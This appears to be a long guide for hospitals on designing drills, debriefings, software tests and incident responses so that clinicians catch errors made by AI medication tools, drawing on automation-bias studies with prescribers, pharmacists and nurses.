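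People also need to know what will happen to their results. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, Abdulmohdi (2026) assured the 23 students in a simulation that taking part would not affect their academic standing, and excluded anyone he supervised or might have to assess. A hospital can apply the same principle by keeping line managers out of the room and giving them only group results. If the hospital wants to use a simulation to decide who may work with an AI tool, it should say so in advance, let people practise first and offer a second attempt, because a single missed error is weak evidence about anyone's competence.

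### Time pressure and interruptions

The Imperial physicians had no time limit and no other patients to see, and they chose their own dose before the AI's appeared. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation could not reproduce the competing demands of a real unit. Because the doses were also extreme, 83% seems more like a result for good conditions than an estimate for a busy night.

It is uncertain how much worse people do in a hurry. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI whose estimates were sometimes badly wrong. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

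The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert had been right without the AI but switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's mistake. An estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. The 280 estimates include images on which the AI was right, so the rate was higher among images on which it was wrong.

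When the experts were misled, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. That difference could be due to chance, because each group had only 19 estimates and the spread was wide. There is stronger evidence that experts gave the AI more weight when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without. The AI still improved their accuracy overall, so time pressure is not a reason to remove it.

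Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. A drill can imitate that pressure by giving a participant a queue of orders and the time the job normally allows. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, which can tempt clinicians to save time by reviewing its output less carefully. A drill that gives people ten minutes for a two-minute job would hide this problem.

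Interruptions should also be scripted, with every participant getting the same one at the same point, so that the drill isn't harder for some than for others. For example, the phone could ring just after the participant opens the chart and before they approve the dose, with a caller who needs an answer about another patient. Beginners should first do some cases without interruptions. If they catch errors in those cases but miss similar ones when interrupted, they already know how to check, and more teaching about AI is unlikely to help much.

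### The debriefing

After a drill, a facilitator leads a discussion of what participants did and why. People don't reliably report what they paid attention to. Nagendran and colleagues found no relationship between how useful physicians said an explanation was and how much they had looked at it. Abdulmohdi asked students to think aloud during a 15-minute simulation with a deteriorating patient, then discussed it with them while they watched a video of it. The most common reasoning error he identified during the simulation was collecting information in an order that missed vital signs of trouble, while in the discussion it was judging the patient by resemblance to a typical case.

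A video or a log of which screens the participant opened can supply details the participant forgets. Thinking aloud is useful in slow cases, but talking adds to the participant's workload and may change how they work, so it is poorly suited to a drill about time pressure.

The facilitator should ask the first four questions below before revealing which advice was wrong, because people who know the answer tend to believe they suspected it all along. Facilitators can adapt the wording.

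1. **What did you see?** "Tell me what you knew about this patient before the AI's recommendation appeared."
2. **What did you expect?** "What dose would you have given? How far from that did the AI's dose have to be before you would have worried?"
3. **What did you check?** "After you saw the recommendation, where did you look? What did it say there?"
4. **What decided it?** "Why did you accept, change or stop the dose?"

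The facilitator then explains which advice was wrong, shows the evidence and plays the relevant part of the video.

5. **Where was the clue?** "At what point could you have found this? What got in the way?"
6. **What about the good advice?** "You stopped this dose, which was correct. What could have settled your doubt quickly?"
7. **What would you do at work?** "It is three in the morning and you are not sure. Whom do you call, and what do you tell the nurse to do while you wait?"

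The last question is especially important for junior staff. At Imperial, they asked for a second opinion more often than senior physicians did (70% compared with 28%), but asking protects patients only if someone is available to give one.

Someone who missed an error may feel ashamed, particularly in front of colleagues. The facilitator can start by asking a participant who caught the error how they noticed it, or say how many people in earlier groups missed it. Nobody should have to watch their own mistake on a shared screen without agreeing to it.

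### Planting errors in live work

A simulation cannot fully show how people behave when they do not know they are being tested. Many airports test screeners during real work with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the picture learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

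The planted images may also help screeners find real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea with students who searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, planting extra letters raised the share that students found from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted most often. Detection improved even when nobody told the students which letters were planted, apparently because they came to expect that letter more often. Feedback still seemed worthwhile because it ensured that students knew about the planted letters they had missed.

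Planting errors in routine work would show a hospital how many errors staff miss under normal pressure. It would also keep staff from expecting no errors just because the AI is usually accurate. But hospitals differ from airports in several ways that limit the comparison.

The most serious difference is that missing a planted error can harm a patient. A baggage screener who overlooks a projected gun lets through a bag with no gun in it, but if a pharmacist overlooks a planted wrong dose in a real patient's record, a nurse may give it. Even a planted error that the pharmacist catches takes up time that a real patient needed, and staff who know about the tests might dismiss a genuine error as another test.

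The benefit is also likely to be narrow. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two letters, the students got no better at finding the other, which fits the Berlin results on practising only one kind of failure. The researchers also planted at least one letter for every five ordinary trials. In a pharmacy with 1,000 orders a day, that ratio would mean at least 200 fake orders. A few a week might measure how well people check, but there is little reason to think so few would keep them alert.

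Fakes can also be recognisable. Screeners rated 34% of the projected images at the European airport as showing a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Pharmacists could similarly learn to spot fake patients by their lack of previous admissions.

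*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different kind of live test, borrowed from aviation. Where AI has become routine, a hospital could switch it off without notice and see whether staff still work safely. This gives no one false information, but it does not show whether staff would catch an AI error, and it is acceptable only where care without the AI is safe.

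On balance, hospitals should keep planted errors in simulations and out of real patients' records. The best candidate for an exception is a task like baggage screening, in which staff judge one image or order at a time and the software can reveal the test as soon as they answer. A hospital that tries it needs safeguards that still work when the person being tested misses the error:

- **Use fictional patients.** Nobody should alter a real patient's scan, order or record, even for a minute.
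- **Block the next step.** The software should make it impossible to dispense, print, bill for or give anything from a planted order. The hospital should test the block with a harmless item first.
- **Reveal the error at once.** The participant should learn that the order was a test before moving to the next one, whether or not they caught it.
- **Put someone in charge of each error.** That person keeps a list, watches the test as it happens, can cancel it and confirms at the end of the shift that every planted item has gone.
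- **Make it expire.** If the network fails or the person in charge is called away, the item should disappear by itself.
- **Choose the time.** There should be no tests during emergencies or when the unit is short of staff.

Simulations also need some of these precautions, especially on a working ward. A practice syringe or a printed order can end up in the wrong tray. Everything in the drill should carry a clear "training only" label, and somebody should count the items before and after.

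## Drills for prescribing, dispensing and giving medicines

Prescribers, pharmacists and nurses can all miss the same AI error, but they need separate drills because they have different information and different chances to catch it. A prescriber knows why the patient needs the drug, a pharmacist may see little more than the prescription, and a nurse can see the patient but did not choose the dose. The cases suggested here are invented, and a hospital pharmacist should check them against local guidelines before staff use them.

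### Prescribers: missing warnings and false alarms

The 2017 experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is a good model for a prescribing drill. It used simulated alerts, but the same design works for a modern AI tool. In the experiment, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree entered medicines for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

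For three patients, the software warned about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it falsely warned about a safe medicine and not about the dangerous one. For the remaining three, the alerts were off and the students knew it. The researchers told everyone that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
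|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts caused both omission and commission errors, even though the students were told to double-check. The students also prescribed poorly without any help, so the wrong alerts account for only part of the 77.8%. Alerts that usually worked would still be worth having. By these figures, and ignoring false alarms, the alerts would have to miss about 59% of dangerous orders before students missed more errors with them than without them.

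Many students made mistakes even after opening the drug reference. In one scenario with wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students opened the reference, which triggered an interrupting task. Of those 116, 79% still missed the dangerous medicine and 59% left out the safe one. The false alert linked to the reference entry for the medicine it flagged, so many students probably read only about that medicine. A trainer should record which entries people open, as well as whether they open any.

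The experiment always paired a missing warning with a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false warning may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking, so the results do not show how many would have missed the error if the software had simply stayed silent. A drill should put the two failures in separate cases. This version has 12 patients with four or five medicines each:

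| Patients | What the software does | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gives no warning, and nothing is wrong | Routine medicines on admission | Prescribe them all |
| 2 | Gives a correct warning | Warns about amoxicillin for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy | Choose another antibiotic |
| 2 | Misses a dangerous order | Gives no warning about trimethoprim for a patient who takes methotrexate | Choose another antibiotic |
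| 1 | Gives a false warning | Warns that a penicillin allergy rules out azithromycin | Check the reference, prescribe the drug and record the reason |
| 2 | Is switched off | One list includes ibuprofen for a patient with a bleeding stomach ulcer | Leave out the ibuprofen and choose another painkiller |

The second missed order should involve a different mistake, such as methotrexate prescribed daily instead of weekly, which can kill. The trainer needs a practice copy of the prescribing system with editable alerts. If the supplier cannot provide one, printed screens will do. Participants also need a short history for each patient and the drug reference they use at work.

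In the experiment, students were supposed to leave out any medicine they thought was wrong, but in 36 cases they appear to have replaced a dangerous medicine with another one. Doctors would often do the same because the patient still needs treatment, so a drill should allow substitutions. The trainer should also expect errors unrelated to the alerts and count them separately. These made up about 30% of the students' prescribing errors and were mostly slips in copying the list.

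Participants should write down why they override a warning. Students who overrode correct alerts often gave the condition they were treating, such as "vomiting", or noted that the patient usually took the drug. Those are reasons to treat the patient, but they do not show that the drug is safe. Students who overrode false alerts often pointed out that the reference did not list the problem, which does address the warning. In the debriefing, the trainer can read out a few reasons and ask the group which would justify an override.

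The experiment found no effect from interruptions or longer medicine lists. This is weak evidence that doctors can cope with them, because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and students had plenty of time to resume it. Only seven of the 120 students had any previous training in electronic prescribing. Experienced doctors may do better, which a hospital can test by running the drill with them.

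### Pharmacists reviewing orders: what the AI cannot see

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that screens prescriptions before a pharmacist reviews them. They ran an LLM on a Shanghai teaching hospital's own server, with the drugs' package inserts as its reference, and had it check 213 of the hospital's past prescriptions with the patients' identities removed. One of two junior pharmacists reviewed each prescription alone, and the other reviewed it with the AI's warnings.

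Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions to be inappropriate. The junior pharmacists caught 34 of these (55%) on their own and 61 (98%) with the AI. With the AI, their average time per prescription also fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1, and they did not reject appropriate prescriptions more often. This is a large benefit, but only two pharmacists took part, both in their first two years of practice, so it may not apply to senior staff.

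The AI flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the study cannot show what pharmacists do when it misses one. Pharmacists reviewed each of the 213 prescriptions faster with the AI, including the 136 it had not flagged. This did no harm in the study, but a pharmacist who spends less time on an unflagged prescription has less chance to notice a problem the AI missed.

The AI flagged 15 prescriptions that the senior pharmacists had considered sound. The junior pharmacists dismissed 10 of these warnings and accepted 5. They also dismissed one correct warning. When the senior pharmacists looked again, they decided that three prescriptions they had passed were inappropriate. The reported totals imply that these three were among the five accepted warnings. If so, only two false alarms misled the junior pharmacists. The second review was not blinded, so knowing that others had flagged these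 prescriptions may have influenced the senior pharmacists.

None of the 213 prescriptions had a clinically significant drug interaction or a confirmed contraindication. In 51 cases the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis, and the other problems were 11 wrong doses and 5 duplicated treatments. The AI had no access to information about allergies, kidney function or earlier prescriptions. It was also weak on interactions, which accounted for 8 of the 10 hallucinations that remained when it used the package inserts.

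Pharmacists cannot count on knowing more about drugs than the AI does. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) reports that LLMs consistently outperformed pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions in textbook cases. In practice, a pharmacist's main advantage may be access to facts the AI lacks, such as a recent blood test result or a drug prescribed at another clinic. The drill should therefore include errors that pharmacists can find only by opening the patient's record.

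This drill uses 20 fictional prescriptions, each with the AI's verdict and a one-page record:

| Prescriptions | AI's verdict | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Correctly finds no problem | An ordinary repeat prescription | Approve it |
| 4 | Gives a correct warning | Paracetamol appears twice, once alone and once in a combination tablet | Hold it and ask the prescriber to remove one |
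| 1 | Misses an interaction | Passes clarithromycin, but the record lists simvastatin from another clinic | Hold it and discuss another antibiotic with the prescriber |
| 1 | Misses a contraindication | Passes metformin, but last week's eGFR was 22, below the US label's limit of 30 | Hold it and call the prescriber |
| 2 | Gives a false warning | Says propranolol does not suit a diagnosis of migraine | Confirm that the label includes migraine prevention, then approve it |

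Without the AI, the Shanghai pharmacists would need about 46 minutes for 20 prescriptions, plus time to read the records. A trainer who wants to test hurried checking can allow about half that time, which is close to the pharmacists' pace with the AI.

When pharmacists dismiss a warning, they should state the fact that makes it wrong. This matters because false alarms will probably make up a larger share of warnings in everyday work than they did in Shanghai, and frequent false alarms can lead to alert fatigue. About 80% of the warnings in Shanghai were correct, but 29% of the prescriptions were inappropriate. Liu and colleagues estimate that if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, about 35% of the same system's warnings would be correct.

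Liu and colleagues also recommend regularly auditing prescriptions that the AI has not flagged. An audit would give the trainer real examples of what the local system misses, which make better drill cases than invented ones.

### Pharmacists checking pills: confidence displays

After the pharmacist approves an order, someone has to check that the bottle contains the right drug. Researchers at the University of Michigan have studied how pharmacists do this with image-recognition AI. The pharmacist sees a reference photograph beside a photograph of the filled bottle, then accepts or rejects the bottle. The AI shows a tick or a cross for each of four features of the tablet: imprint, colour, shape and score line. Four ticks mean the AI recommends accepting the bottle.

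In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to check 100 bottles with the AI and 100 without it. Half of the pharmacists saw only the ticks and crosses. The other half also saw a graph of 50 estimates of how likely the AI's identification was to be right. A tall green peak meant high confidence, and a flat, multicoloured graph meant low confidence.

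| Bottle and AI advice | Correct without AI | Correct with ticks only | Correct with ticks and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI accepts it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The figures without AI repeat because there was no advice by which to separate the cases. The trials without AI also used different bottles from the AI trials, so comparisons between the columns are less certain.

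Lester and colleagues conclude that the graph protected pharmacists from accepting a wrong drug when the AI accepted it. The evidence is thin, because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. With 15 pharmacists in each group, each percentage comes from 30 decisions. Pharmacists made 25 correct decisions with the graph and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The false-alarm results are based on 240 decisions in each group. Pharmacists who saw the graph accepted 86.2% of the correct drugs that the AI had rejected, compared with 81.2% for those who saw only ticks. Both groups did worse than pharmacists without AI. Rejecting a correct drug means checking or filling the bottle again, but it doesn't give a patient the wrong drug.

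The graph also seems to have made pharmacists more cautious about correctly filled bottles. For every 1,000 of these that the AI accepted, they would have rejected 59 with the graph and 8 without it. A pharmacy considering such a display has to decide whether the still uncertain benefit is worth the extra work.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the eye-tracking results of the same experiment in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. Without AI, the pharmacists always looked first at one of the two photographs. With AI, they looked first at the ticks and crosses in about 42% of trials. They typically looked at the filled bottle for 1.3 seconds when the advice was wrong, compared with 0.8 seconds when it was right, so they often looked more closely when the advice and the pills disagreed. A trainer could ask pharmacists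 to read the imprint on the tablet before looking at the AI's result, though the experiment did not test whether this helps.

Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* that the pharmacists who saw the graph also trusted the AI more by the end, though this does not show that they made better decisions.

### Advice before or after the pharmacist decides

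The later Michigan study, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, tested 50 pharmacists with two versions of the AI. One version showed its ticks and crosses from the start. The other appeared only after the pharmacist had decided, and only if its result differed, with a prompt to confirm or change the decision. After each bottle, pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

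Trust changed by an average of about 16 points when the AI challenged a decision, 6 points when its advice was visible from the start and 3 points when it stayed hidden because it agreed. Across both versions, trust changed by about 16 points after the AI made an error and 3 points after it was right. A pharmacist who has just seen an error may therefore trust the AI less on the next few bottles, so a trainer should mix correct and incorrect advice throughout the drill.

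The study also reports that trust fell most when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right drug. This finding is doubtful. Each pharmacist should have seen 16 right drugs wrongly rejected by each version, or 800 decisions in all, but the results list only 76 for the version with early advice and 90 for the other. About 800 decisions appear under a different type of error, so the labels may have been swapped.

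The study measured trust rather than accuracy, so it does not show which timing helps pharmacists catch more errors. It cites two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came after their own decision. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better with early advice, and those who received it later rarely changed their minds. Until there is better evidence, a drill should use the same timing as the pharmacy's software.

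The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79%. At 98.5%, a pharmacist would have had to check about 1,400 bottles, instead of 100, to see 21 errors. They did not go lower because earlier work suggested that automation can do more harm than good when it is less than about 70% reliable.

They did this by choosing more of the photographs that the AI had really misidentified, so the errors resembled those that would occur in a pharmacy. In 93% of them, the AI had confused two drugs of the same colour and shape. As in the other simulations, though, errors were far more common than in everyday work.

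A pharmacy can copy this approach by saving photographs of its own AI's mistakes. If it has none, a trainer can photograph pairs of similar tablets from stock. A drill with 60 bottles would take less than ten minutes at the speed of the Michigan pharmacists and could include:

- **44 right drugs that the AI accepts.** The pharmacist should accept them.
- **8 wrong drugs that the AI rejects.** The pharmacist should reject them and send them back for refilling.
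- **5 wrong drugs that the AI accepts.** These should be the same colour and shape as the right drug but have a different imprint, such as another strength of the same medicine. The pharmacist should read the imprint and reject them.
- **3 right drugs that the AI rejects.** The imprint could be partly hidden in the main photograph and clear in a second one. The pharmacist should ask for the second photograph, then accept the bottle.

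The drill has more cases in which the AI wrongly accepts a drug than the Michigan experiment did, because this error is the most likely to harm a patient. Five such cases per person are still too few to judge an individual pharmacist, but 20 pharmacists would make 100 of these decisions. In a training session, pharmacists should learn the correct answer after each bottle, as they did in Michigan.

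### Nurses: a rate that does not fit the patient

A nurse may be the first person to compare an AI's suggestion with the patient's current condition. A good drill gives the nurse a suggestion that looks reasonable but is dangerous given that condition.

In an example drill, a 58-year-old man with type 1 diabetes is recovering from surgery and receiving insulin through a drip at 3 units an hour. The AI recommends increasing the rate to 4 units an hour, based on a high blood glucose reading of 14 mmol/L (252 mg/dL) from two hours ago. The patient is now sweating, shaky and confused. If the nurse measures his glucose again, the trainer hands over a card showing 3.1 mmol/L (56 mg/dL), which is dangerously low. More insulin could cause a seizure or kill him.

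The trainer needs an actor or a mannequin, a chart, a picture of the AI's recommendation, a glucose meter and an infusion pump not connected to anyone. An actor can show confusion and shaking better than most mannequins. A second trainer waits by a phone to play the doctor.

The nurse should:

1. look at the patient before changing the pump
2. measure his glucose
3. reject the increase, pause the insulin and treat the low glucose according to the hospital's protocol
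4. call the doctor with the new reading, the AI's recommendation and what has been done
5. agree when to measure again and when to restart the insulin, because a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot safely go without it for long.

The doctor on the phone first replies, "The system is usually right, so go up to 4." The nurse should repeat the reading and refuse. If the nurse increases the rate, the trainer stops the case and discusses whether the nurse missed the signs or noticed them but felt unable to disagree. A nurse who missed the signs needs more practice at checking the patient, while one who noticed them but increased the rate anyway needs practice at refusing. In the second case, the hospital also has to make clear that nurses may withhold a dose they believe is unsafe.

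Other nurses, or the same nurse on another day, should get a version where the increase is correct. The patient is comfortable, a new glucose reading is still 14 mmol/L, and the hospital's protocol also calls for 4 units an hour. A nurse who refuses this increase leaves the patient's glucose too high.

Two shorter cases can test how nurses respond when the AI misses a problem and when its advice is sound. In the first, a patient with a pulse of 42 is due a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the AI gives no warning. The nurse should withhold the dose and call the prescriber. In the second, the AI recommends withholding a blood-pressure tablet because the latest reading is 88/50. The nurse should repeat the measurement, then accept the advice and tell the prescriber.

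Very little research shows whether such drills work. *AI Tools for Teaching the Safe Administration of Medications in Nursing* (de Oliveira, Ghirotti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of AI as a teaching tool and found that only two of 545 records met its criteria. One study, in Israel, tested a chatbot that gave short lessons, and the other, in South Korea, tested LLM-based tools. Both reported better knowledge and better performance in simulated tasks, but neither measured medication errors with real patients.

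Even those two studies were about using AI to teach nurses, not about how nurses check AI. The argument for the insulin drill therefore depends on experiments with other groups, mainly students, doctors and pharmacists. Nurses could plausibly learn from practising on realistic failures too, but a hospital should try the drill with a small group before making it compulsory.

### Testing whether the software gives a warning

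A hospital can also test the software itself by entering dangerous orders for fictional patients and recording whether a warning appears. The best-known example is a test from the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals. Almost 3,000 hospitals used it in 2024.

Under Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025), the hospital enters 9 to 13 fictional patients, with details such as age, diagnosis and laboratory results, into its live ordering system or an exact copy. A doctor or other prescriber who regularly orders medicines then enters the test orders, writes down any advice that appears and cancels each order before entering the next. The hospital has three hours to set up the patients and another three to enter the orders and report the results.

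If a hospital runs the test on its live system, it has to tell the relevant departments beforehand so that nobody fills the test orders or bills for them. Some hospitals show fewer alerts to senior doctors than to trainees. They have to run the test at the setting that shows the fewest alerts, so that alerts only trainees see don't raise the score.

According to Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026), seven of the eight categories in the test contain orders that could seriously harm a patient. The eighth contains orders for which an interrupting alert would mainly add to alert fatigue. To check that hospitals report honestly and carefully, the test also includes some orders that should produce no warning. A hospital that reports warnings for these orders can have its test marked incomplete.

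Under the standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), prescribers must enter at least 85% of a hospital's inpatient medication orders in a system that checks for errors. The system must also warn about at least 60% of the common, serious errors in a test, so a hospital can meet the standard with software that misses two in five of them.

The results depend heavily on local settings. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial drug database that many hospitals use to generate alerts. With every alert switched on, the database scored 94%. Hospitals using it in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. Their systems warned about only 81.2% of orders that could have killed a patient. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the database, and the comparison does not account for the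 annoyance of having every alert switched on. Still, the range among hospitals shows that buying a good product does not guarantee useful warnings.

In 2024, scores ranged from 26% to 89% across 16 hospitals in one group, even though they all had the same record system and drug database. A hospital therefore needs its own test result rather than one from its supplier or a sister hospital.

In the software test, the prescriber only has to write down what the software does, so the test does not show whether staff would notice a missing warning or obey one that appeared. In a staff drill, the trainer decides in advance what the software will do and assesses how the prescriber responds. The hospital should change the settings if the software test goes badly, but staff who do badly in the drill may need more practice, more time or a safer workflow.

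A rough calculation shows why both tests matter. Suppose a hospital's software warns about 65.7% of dangerous orders, and its doctors behave like the students in the e-prescribing experiment. They would miss 8.3% of the orders with a warning and 77.8% of those without one, or about 32% overall. If better settings made the software warn about 94% of dangerous orders, the doctors would miss about 12% overall. To match that through training alone, the hospital would have to cut the miss rate for orders without a warning from 77.8% to about 20%, which would be very difficult. The estimate assumes that doctors would be as attentive to the extra alerts as to the earlier ones, but alert fatigue could make them less so.

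Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for medication orders in a similar way at least once a year, and perhaps more often, because their performance can drift as the data change. If the tool is an LLM, its answers can vary, so the tester should enter each dangerous order several times, with small changes in wording, and record how often the warning appears.

A hospital should run the software test before writing the staff drill. Any dangerous order that produces no warning is a realistic case for the drill, because staff could also get no warning at work. In 2018, for example, the hospitals in the database study warned about only 36.1% of orders that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis. The trainer should write new patients and orders for the drill, because hospitals need written permission to use Leapfrog's test material for anything other than taking part in its survey.

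## What to do when an AI error is found

When a nurse or pharmacist finds an AI error during patient care, the same error may already have affected other patients. Faulty software misreads every similar weight until someone stops it, whereas a doctor who misreads a weight usually does so once. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's AI evaluation programme, warns that AI can repeat an error across many patients before anyone recognises it.

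### The response step by step

The person who finds the error starts at the top of this list, and colleagues take over the later steps as they become available.

1. **Make the patient safe.** Withhold the dose or stop the infusion, check the patient and call for urgent help if they are unwell.
2. **Stop or reverse the order.** Cancel it and any repeat doses, and retrieve doses that the pharmacy has already sent. A nurse who cannot cancel orders goes straight to step 3.
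3. **Tell the responsible clinician.** They decide whether the patient needs tests, an antidote or closer monitoring.
4. **Correct the record.** Add a note explaining the change, so that the next clinician does not repeat the error.
5. **Save the evidence.** Keep the tool's input, its output, the software version and the time.
6. **Look for other patients** with the same problem.
7. **Decide whether to switch the tool off.**
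8. **Tell the patient** what happened.
9. **Report the error** inside and outside the hospital.
10. **Tell staff** what the investigation found and what has changed.

Someone should take a screenshot before step 4, because the tool may recalculate when the record changes and erase its original advice. Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) argue in *After harm involving AI* that investigators need to reconstruct how the AI's output entered the clinical decision. They do not think this requires examining every computation in the software, but it may require new duties to log and keep evidence. The version number matters because AI products change often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) cite an analysis in *From model failure to system harm* in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

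Correcting the record also means removing wrong AI text from the notes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious harm attributed to the AI. A harmful recommendation therefore does not always injure someone, but it can still mislead the next clinician who reads it.

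A case that didn't involve AI is a good model for step 6. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms one Sunday night. She tested her colleagues' pagers, found that none of them worked, and posted a nurse at the central monitor. The fault affected the whole hospital, and no other unit had noticed.

Staff should talk to the patient as soon as the responsible clinician knows the basic facts. In England, healthcare providers must legally tell patients and apologise when an incident causes harm above a set threshold. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* (2026) describes Canadian guidelines under which staff explain the event and the next steps of the investigation, and can reimburse some expenses without admitting legal liability. A doctor might say, "You received about twice the right dose of your blood thinner. Our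 software suggested it and we did not catch the mistake. I am sorry." Admitting the missed check matters because blaming only the software would leave out the staff who approved the dose. Those staff may also need support, which Australia's national disclosure framework includes.

### Whether to switch the tool off

The manager in charge of the hospital at night should have the authority to switch off an AI tool without waiting for the supplier or a committee. For a tool that suggests doses, an unnecessary pause usually slows work for a few hours, but a delay could lead to more overdoses. The manager can pause the tool as soon as a second case appears, while the search for other affected patients continues.

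The decision is harder when the tool warns about dangerous orders. In the e-prescribing experiment, students missed far fewer dangerous medicines with correct alerts than with none. If one rule is faulty, switching off every warning could cause more harm than the fault. The hospital may be able to disable only that rule or go back to the previous version. If it cannot, it could keep the warnings on and have a pharmacist check the orders that the faulty rule covers.

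Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend setting thresholds in advance for when to pause an AI tool. A hospital could, for example, pause a dosing tool after one potentially fatal error or two similar errors of any severity. They present their controls as proposals that still need testing. Staff should also test the off switch, because old suggestions may stay on screen or in half-finished orders after the tool is turned off.

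### A tabletop exercise: pounds read as kilograms

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency. This invented case takes about 90 minutes and needs a nurse, a doctor, a pharmacist, a night manager, a patient-safety officer and the dosing tool's clinical and technical owners. A facilitator reads out each development and asks who would decide what to do next.

The hospital's AI dosing tool received an update at 02:00 on Tuesday. Most wards record weights in kilograms, but the emergency department uses pounds. The old version converted pounds to kilograms, while the new one processes every weight as kilograms. A woman with a clot in her leg and healthy kidneys weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kg. She should receive 70 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours, but the tool uses a weight of 154 kg and suggests 150 mg.

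| Time | What the group learns | Who decides what | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 21:40 | The woman's second 150 mg dose is due, and she looks far lighter than 150 kg | The nurse withholds the dose, checks for bleeding and calls the doctor | The nurse gives it because the pharmacy approved it |
| 21:50 | She is stable but has a large new bruise | The doctor cancels the order, requests blood tests and considers protamine, which partly reverses enoxaparin | The doctor reorders with the tool and gets 150 mg again |
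| 22:05 | Her record says 154 lb, but the tool shows 154 kg | The pharmacist saves both screens and checks other patients | Someone assumes a typing error and changes the weight first |
| 22:15 | A second patient has the same problem | The night manager switches off dose suggestions | Everyone waits for the supplier to call back |
| 22:30 | Fourteen doses that the tool suggested are due before midnight | The pharmacist decides which to recalculate first | Staff hear about the fault only by email, or delay an urgent antibiotic |
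| 23:00 | The technical owner can list every suggestion since the update | The pharmacist and technical owner choose the search terms | They search only for enoxaparin |
| Thu 00:30 | The search finds 31 wrong doses | The on-call doctors decide how to treat each patient | Staff work through the list alphabetically |
| 09:00 | The patients are awake and the supplier wants details | A senior doctor speaks to the patients, and the safety officer files the reports | Each person assumes that someone else has reported it |
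| Mon 10:00 | The supplier offers a corrected version | The tool's two owners decide whether to restart it | They test only the case that failed |

The search takes the most thought. In this example, the tool made 600 suggestions after the update, 40 of them for patients with weights in pounds. For each suggestion, the technical owner divides the weight the tool used by the patient's true weight in kilograms. A result near 2.2 means the tool treated pounds as kilograms. If the tool did not log the weight, the pharmacist can work it out from the dose, since 150 mg at 1 mg/kg means the tool used 150 kg. Looking only for implausible weights would miss some errors, because a 20 kg child weighs 44 pounds, and 44 kg would look normal for a teenager.

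A search limited to drugs dosed by weight would find only 27 of the 31 errors. The other four involve kidney function, because the Cockcroft-Gault formula also uses weight. A patient whose true creatinine clearance is 25 mL/min would appear to have 55, and the tool would not suggest the lower dose that some drugs need. The facilitator can wait to see whether anyone raises this point.

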